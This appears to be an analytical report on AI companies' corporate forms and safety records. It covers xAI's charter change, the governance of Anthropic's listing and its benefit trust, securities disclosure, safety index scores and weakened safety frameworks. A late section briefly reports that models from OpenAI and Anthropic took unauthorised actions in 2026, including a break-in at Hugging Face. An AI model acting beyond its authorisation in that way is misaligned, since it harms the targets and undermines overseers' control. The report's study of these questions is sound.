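Elon Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in March 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission in pursuit of profit. On May 9, 2024, while that suit was still pending, xAI amended its charter to become an ordinary company. The amendment was on file with the state but attracted no public attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

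The amendment had a modest immediate legal effect. Nevada allows the directors of any company to consider employees, customers and society, so xAI's directors could still consider them but no longer had to. The company also no longer had to issue an annual benefit report.

But the change shows how weak public-benefit status is in a company with a controlling founder. The shareholders it is meant to restrain vote on whether to remove it. A two-thirds requirement protects minority shareholders who want to keep the mission only if they have enough votes to block removal. Customers and the public have no say, and xAI didn't have to tell them the result.

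xAI later stopped being an independent company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit company, then listed its shares in June. In a little over three years, one lab had been a benefit corporation, an ordinary private company and part of a listed one. A regulator using form-based rules would have had to reclassify it twice.

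### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million of them, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The banks that handled the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million from the company, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, or $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The widely reported figure of $81.3 billion leaves out those additional shares. At the valuation of about $1.5 trillion given in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026), the public bought roughly 6 percent of the company.

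Other technology companies have made promises to the public when they listed their shares. The Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose is in its charter, so its directors must consider it. But experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

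### Who controls Anthropic's board

According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold a special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they effectively choose the other three.

Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote that share. If no four agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting the founders' majority. The share disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days.

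The board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer would need longer to replace the directors, but so would ordinary shareholders unhappy with them.

The trust has less power over the company than its board majority suggests. Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise the company, but they influence it mainly by choosing directors.

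The trustees had also been slow to use that power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026 because the trustees had not replaced a director who resigned in May. This left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie if the two groups had disagreed about a release.

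Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports him. The four trustees in late October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. They may be very good at judging executives, but they would need others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

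### How the trust can end

The trust's power also depends on how easily someone can abolish it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, describes the original terms. A supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time. The paper calls this a failsafe to protect stockholders from the trustees.

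Outsiders couldn't check the details because the trust agreement was unpublished, as loops noted just before the listing. The public charter allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so any way around the trustees had to be in the trust agreement.

After the listing, ending the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. Outside investors can no longer remove it by themselves, and any one co-founder can block its removal. But the shareholder vote now requires only a majority, rather than the supermajority required under the old terms.

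If the founders' 50.1 percent counts towards that majority, the second condition adds nothing to the first. Mowshowitz instead says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes may come from a special class of employee stock that Anthropic created, which votes only on certain matters and carries no claim on profit. In that case, the founders would need to persuade their staff, but the trustees have no veto under either account.

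The new terms make sense if the main threat to Anthropic's mission is impatient investors, but they offer much less protection if the founders come to value growth over safety. A PBC without a charitable parent also lacks the protection of an attorney general, which OpenAI's mission had when the company tried to end nonprofit control.

### Delaying a model for two months

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would sell very well, and its safety staff ask for two more months of tests.

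Anthropic's executives would normally decide whether to delay a dangerous product for two months to check it. If they delay it, public shareholders can complain or sell their shares, but they can't vote the directors out. Shareholders could sue over the balancing duty, but they would almost certainly lose, because a reasonable person could easily approve such a delay.

If the executives want to release the model immediately, the board can overrule them. In October, the board's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both trust appointees. They could take the staff's concerns to the full board. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree, they can outvote the other three directors. The trustees can replace a director who refuses to support the delay, though that might take longer than the tests.

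The founders could then threaten to end the trust. All seven would have to agree, and two months is a short time to organise a shareholder vote, but the trustees would know that if they won this dispute, they might lose their power in later ones. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally in such a dispute and "neutralize" the trustees' control.

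Employees would have a lot of money at stake. They hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's stock, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. If the shares fell 10 percent on news of the delay, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper. If the total includes the founders, who own about $20 billion each, the average holding for everyone else would be about $17 million and the average loss $1.7 million. Staff other than the founders could sell at most a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

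Each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper. They have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, so most of that loss would fall on the causes they support. This weakens the personal motive to rush, although a founder might still want more to give away.

A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's shares would wipe out $150 billion of market value, far more than two months of lost sales could justify. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the delay cost it a quarter of its revenue for two months, it would lose $2.8 billion. For the shares to fall by 10 percent, investors would have to believe that customers were leaving for good, or that Anthropic was losing the race to use its models to build better ones. Mowshowitz identifies that race as the core of the company's business plan. A delay to a model that does much of the company's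 research could therefore alarm investors more than a delay to an ordinary product.

Tallarita expects investors to find ways to pressure the company if safety decisions hurt its profits. Since they can't outvote the founders, that pressure would have to be financial. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and had $131 billion on hand before the offering. The offering and a $26 billion private placement brought in about $118 billion more before fees. The company expects to pay much of the remainder from revenue, but a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise the rest. Employees who receive part of their pay in stock might also leave for a competitor whose shares were rising, and a staff threat to leave defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

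Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, worries about how employees' wealth will affect Anthropic's culture. She told NPR that having so many multimillionaires on the staff would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". She thinks Anthropic's commitment to the public benefit will really be tested only when that benefit becomes costly.

Dario Amodei answered these doubts at the stock exchange on the first day of trading. According to NPR, he said Anthropic would take whatever time it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could control them. He promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would change this. In his view, the offering made the company financially stronger and so better able to keep this promise.

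He has a point about the money, because a company with about $250 billion in the bank can survive a two-month delay. But the prospectus is more cautious than the speech. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development on its own. The speech and the prospectus are compatible if Amodei was promising only to test each model properly, but they conflict if making a model safe would take so long that competitors overtook Anthropic.

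The banking studies give some reason to expect more risk-taking after a listing, particularly where investors care about short-term results. The effect could be weaker at Anthropic because its public shareholders have much less formal power than most, but its employees have an unusually large stake in the share price. Fried and Reiter's concern about directors with a public mission also applies, since trustees who blocked a release without the staff's support might start a crisis like OpenAI's.

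### What securities law adds

Private labs are still subject to securities law, which forbids any company from deceiving the people who buy its shares. But a listed company has to disclose far more, and do so publicly.

Anthropic must update the public regularly now that it has published its prospectus. A 2023 rule also requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic would have to disclose the theft of an unreleased model, for example, if it judged the theft material. The rule wouldn't require a private lab to tell the public about the same theft, though the lab might have to tell a state agency.

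Liability is also much greater. Buyers can sue over a false statement of an important fact in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Suppose the prospectus had described a safety test that never took place, and the shares fell from $83 to $75 when this came out. The buyers of the 1.127 billion shares could claim up to $8 a share, or about $9 billion, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Directors can also be personally liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so the directors chosen by the trust have good reason to ask how the company knows its safety claims are true.

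Securities disclosure rules protect investors, which limits their use for AI safety. A company must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to other people counts only as far as it could affect the value of the shares, so even perfect disclosure to shareholders would understate the danger to the public. Any damages for a misleading prospectus would also go to investors, not to people harmed by a model.

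Anthropic told investors in its filing that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would prove adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. This warning is honest, and it would also protect the company by making it harder for shareholders to claim later that it had misled them. But it doesn't indicate how likely a failure is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of advanced AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound as normal as possible.

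Courts often treat vague promises as too general for investors to rely on, so Amodei's pledge to take "as long as is necessary" would be difficult to enforce. A claim that a company had run a particular test, or that a model had passed it, would be much easier to check and sue over. Securities law therefore gives companies an incentive to be vague about safety unless another law, such as California's requirement to publish a safety framework, forces them to be specific.

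The disclosures can also reveal less about an AI developer that belongs to a larger company. SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, must disclose an AI incident only if it is important to investors in the company as a whole. The same incident might clearly be important to investors in a company that only built AI models. The same is true of Google's AI work within Alphabet. SpaceX's listing therefore gave the public some information about the former xAI, but probably less than a separate listing would have.

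Most of these disclosure duties do not apply to OpenAI while it remains private, though the public has as much reason to know about the dangers of its models as it does for listed developers. A law meant to inform people outside the company should impose the same duties on listed and private developers.

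## Do AI companies' safety records differ by corporate form?

Nobody counts frontier AI accidents by type of owner. The closest substitutes are outside ratings, which mostly assess what companies publish, and a few studies of whether companies keep their promises. Two public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the main ratings but do badly on a measure of how companies revise their safety commitments.

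### How nine companies scored

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them.

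*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" a step. The scores were based only on the documents, so a company could score well without following its own framework.

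| Company | Form in June 2026 | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Framework, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC, not yet listed | 2.64 | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | PBC that a nonprofit controls | 2.10 | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | 1.76 | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | Listed company | 1.06 | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | Listed company | 0.62 | 0.88 | None published |
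| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | Not rated | 0.87 | None published |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed that month | 1.23 | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Private lab | 0.37 | 0.47 | None published |
| Mistral | Private lab | Not rated | 0.33 | None published |

Three of these companies had a different form in July 2025. OpenAI had not yet become a PBC, Z.ai had not listed its shares, and xAI was an independent private lab.

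No company did well, with a best index score of C+ and a median framework score of 18 percent. The table omits the frameworks from G42 of Abu Dhabi (24 percent), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), Nvidia (16), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). G42 placed third, but SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write G42's framework.

### Credit for being a PBC

One of the index's four governance indicators is the company's legal structure, and the institute describes PBC status as a binding constraint that can override short-term financial pressure. Using the index to compare corporate forms is therefore partly circular, since Anthropic and OpenAI may score higher because they are PBCs. The institute's view of PBC status is also generous, given how hard the balancing duty is to enforce in Delaware.

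The circularity doesn't explain the ranking, though. The overall score is the average of six areas, so governance can be removed by multiplying the score by six, subtracting the governance grade and dividing by five. OpenAI's total is 6 × 2.28, or 13.7. Subtracting about 2.1 for its C in governance leaves 11.6, or 2.3 per area. The same calculation gives Anthropic about 2.6 and Google DeepMind about 2.0, so the order stays the same. (These figures are approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for each area.)

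Some of the individual grades show no advantage for PBCs. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policies, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment. Anthropic got a B-, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, in the area closest to actual conduct, which covers benchmark results, serious incidents and military use.

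### The odds of two PBCs at the top

The institute's December 2025 edition rated eight companies, and The Independent reported that Anthropic came out ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The only two PBCs took the top two places. If form had no bearing on the scores and every order were equally likely, a PBC would come first with probability 2/8, and the other PBC would then come second with probability 1/7:

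2/8 × 1/7 = 1/28

That is about 3.6 percent. With nine companies in the 2026 edition, the chance falls to 2/9 × 1/8, or about 2.8 percent. Researchers often take a result seriously when chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, so this looks like decent evidence. But the two editions aren't independent results, because they cover mostly the same companies and had almost the same reviewers.

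A bigger problem is that other traits fit the 2026 ranking even better.

| Trait | Pattern in the 2026 ranking | Chance if the trait is irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PBC | Two companies take the top two places | 1 in 36 |
| Founded in 2023 | Three companies take the bottom three places | 1 in 84 |
| Answered the institute's survey | Five companies take the top five places | 1 in 126 |

The survey result partly reflects how the index is scored, because companies earn credit for answering and their answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. The age result has no such explanation. But the three companies founded in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are also the only ordinary companies in the table that were not part of a listed company before June 2026, so the ranking can't show whether youth, private ownership or something else lowered their scores.

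A company's country also matters, because laws and expectations about what to publish differ between countries. Among the five companies with American owners, the PBCs still rank first and second, but chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Founders also choose their company's form, and those who worry about AI risk are more likely to write a public purpose into the charter. They are probably also more likely to fund safety research whatever the charter says. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies' safety practices partly share an origin. Money may matter too. Google can afford a large safety staff, and Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI, while the ordinary companies' scores differed by as much as 1.68 points.

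OpenAI's history is more informative than the ranking. OpenAI already ranked second in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published three months before the company became a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its score rose by 0.18 over the next year, while those of Google DeepMind and Meta, which kept the same corporate form, rose by 0.25 and 0.26. Subtracting Google DeepMind's change from OpenAI's gives an estimated conversion effect of −0.07. This gives no sign that becoming a PBC helped, but the difference is far too small to mean anything, especially since the institute had changed some of its indicators and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI both before and after the conversion.

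### Promises that companies didn't keep

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that still hadn't published one. They include Mistral, a private lab; the Technology Innovation Institute, a state developer; and Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks, as did Google, Meta and several other ordinary companies.

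Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although the company had promised in its draft framework to share its evaluation results. The draft also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI dropped those thresholds from the final framework, published in August.

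*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight earlier commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The study divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each one where its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

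Resources and industry ties explain these results better than corporate form. The top six of the 16 companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and four of them were ordinary listed companies. If the ranking were random, those six would fill the top six places only once in 8,008 times. Inflection finished outside the top six and got zero for protecting its models' parameters from theft, though most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. Ten other companies got zero for this. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of such protection, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret.

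### Retreats from safety commitments

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the top three AI companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. The three companies have different ownership structures. The paper doesn't list the promises, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

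The first half of the claim is well supported. The Future of Life Institute found that all three companies, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The second half is harder to establish because it requires evidence that a company evaded a commitment still in force. ARI itself says only that developers "allegedly reinterpreted" their requirements.

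The most detailed evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, one commitment at a time. A change counted if it altered what the company had to do, when, or how firmly it was committed. The table totals the results by company. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document. The last column shows the share of all changes, here including new commitments, that the company's own account did not clearly identify.

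| Company | Revisions traced | Weakened | Strengthened | Share weakened | Not clearly announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 88% | 62% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 73% | 71% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 86% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 65% | No account published |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 58% | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 67% |

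The two public benefit corporations (PBCs) rank worst in this table for weakening their promises. If corporate form made no difference, they would have a 1 in 21 chance of taking the two worst places. Anyone who thinks the index proves that PBCs are safer should, by the same reasoning, conclude from this table that PBCs are quicker to abandon their promises.

Neither conclusion is sound. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, before it became a PBC. Companies that make more commitments have more to withdraw, and the table counts every commitment equally, whether trivial or vital. Zhu also left several smaller Anthropic revisions out of the main comparison because the company had published marked-up copies showing every edit. The coding is another weakness, because Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

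A company can also weaken its safety framework and still have the best one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The changes suggest that competition matters more than corporate form. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a weaker one that depends partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's new framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. A PBC and a listed company have the same reason to make such changes if they expect to lose customers by being stricter than their rivals.

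### Why disclosed incidents mislead

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their models had done things that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's included the break-in at Hugging Face, which was clearly a serious failure. But simply counting each company's disclosures would be a poor way to tell which one is more careful, because the count depends on three things:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

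Suppose a careful developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80 percent of them and discloses 90 percent of those, so the public learns of 72. A careless developer has 300 incidents, detects 30 percent and discloses 20 percent of those, so the public learns of 18. The careful developer appears four times as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents.

A company's public incident count can depend heavily on how much it discloses. If California is right that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, full disclosure would have roughly tripled its public count without making any of its models more dangerous. The count also depends on how much a company tests. A developer that runs a million agents in difficult security tests will probably see more failures than one that runs a thousand.

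Corporate form can also affect disclosure. If Anthropic reports more incidents than OpenAI in 2027, the cause could be the disclosure rules for listed companies rather than riskier behaviour.

Ratings favour companies that publish more, because reviewers have more to credit, although the same disclosures can make a company's incident record look worse. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice.

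### Data for a real test

Independent tests avoid some of this bias because the tester can put the same questions to every company's model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of this kind in December. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals withstand common tricks for getting around them. It provides evidence about how models behave, but it doesn't cover a company's security or the models it uses only internally.

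Current state laws require developers to report only critical incidents. Researchers could compare incident rates across companies if every developer had to use the same definitions, report near misses, and state how much it had used and tested its models. They would still need inspectors to check how many incidents each company had failed to notice.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal system that could supply some of the data needed to compare developers' safety records. It would apply to developers of any corporate form that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly and disclose every quarter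 how far AI had automated their research. The quarterly disclosures would be confidential, and the public would see only an annual summary combining all developers, so comparing types of developer would require giving researchers access to each company's data.

Two other records would help. Zhu proposes that companies list each commitment they change and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. California already requires a company to justify material changes to its framework within 30 days, but a general explanation can satisfy that rule without identifying every change. Regulators could also ask how often a company's safety staff requested a delay and whether they got it. The answers would directly test the main argument for PBCs, which is that their directors are freer to put safety ahead of profit.

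There are so few frontier developers that even perfect records would make it hard to compare corporate forms directly. The best approach would be to compare a company's record before and after it changes form, for example by listing on a stock exchange, with the records of companies that kept the same form. If listing had no effect, a company's record would be about as likely to improve as to worsen relative to those companies. There would then be a 1 in 32 chance that five listings were all followed by a worse record, so five is roughly the smallest number that could be persuasive. Z.ai, SpaceX with xAI, and Anthropic all listed in 2026, and DeepSeek and OpenAI may follow. Regulators would have to start collecting data on DeepSeek and OpenAI now to have records from before they list.
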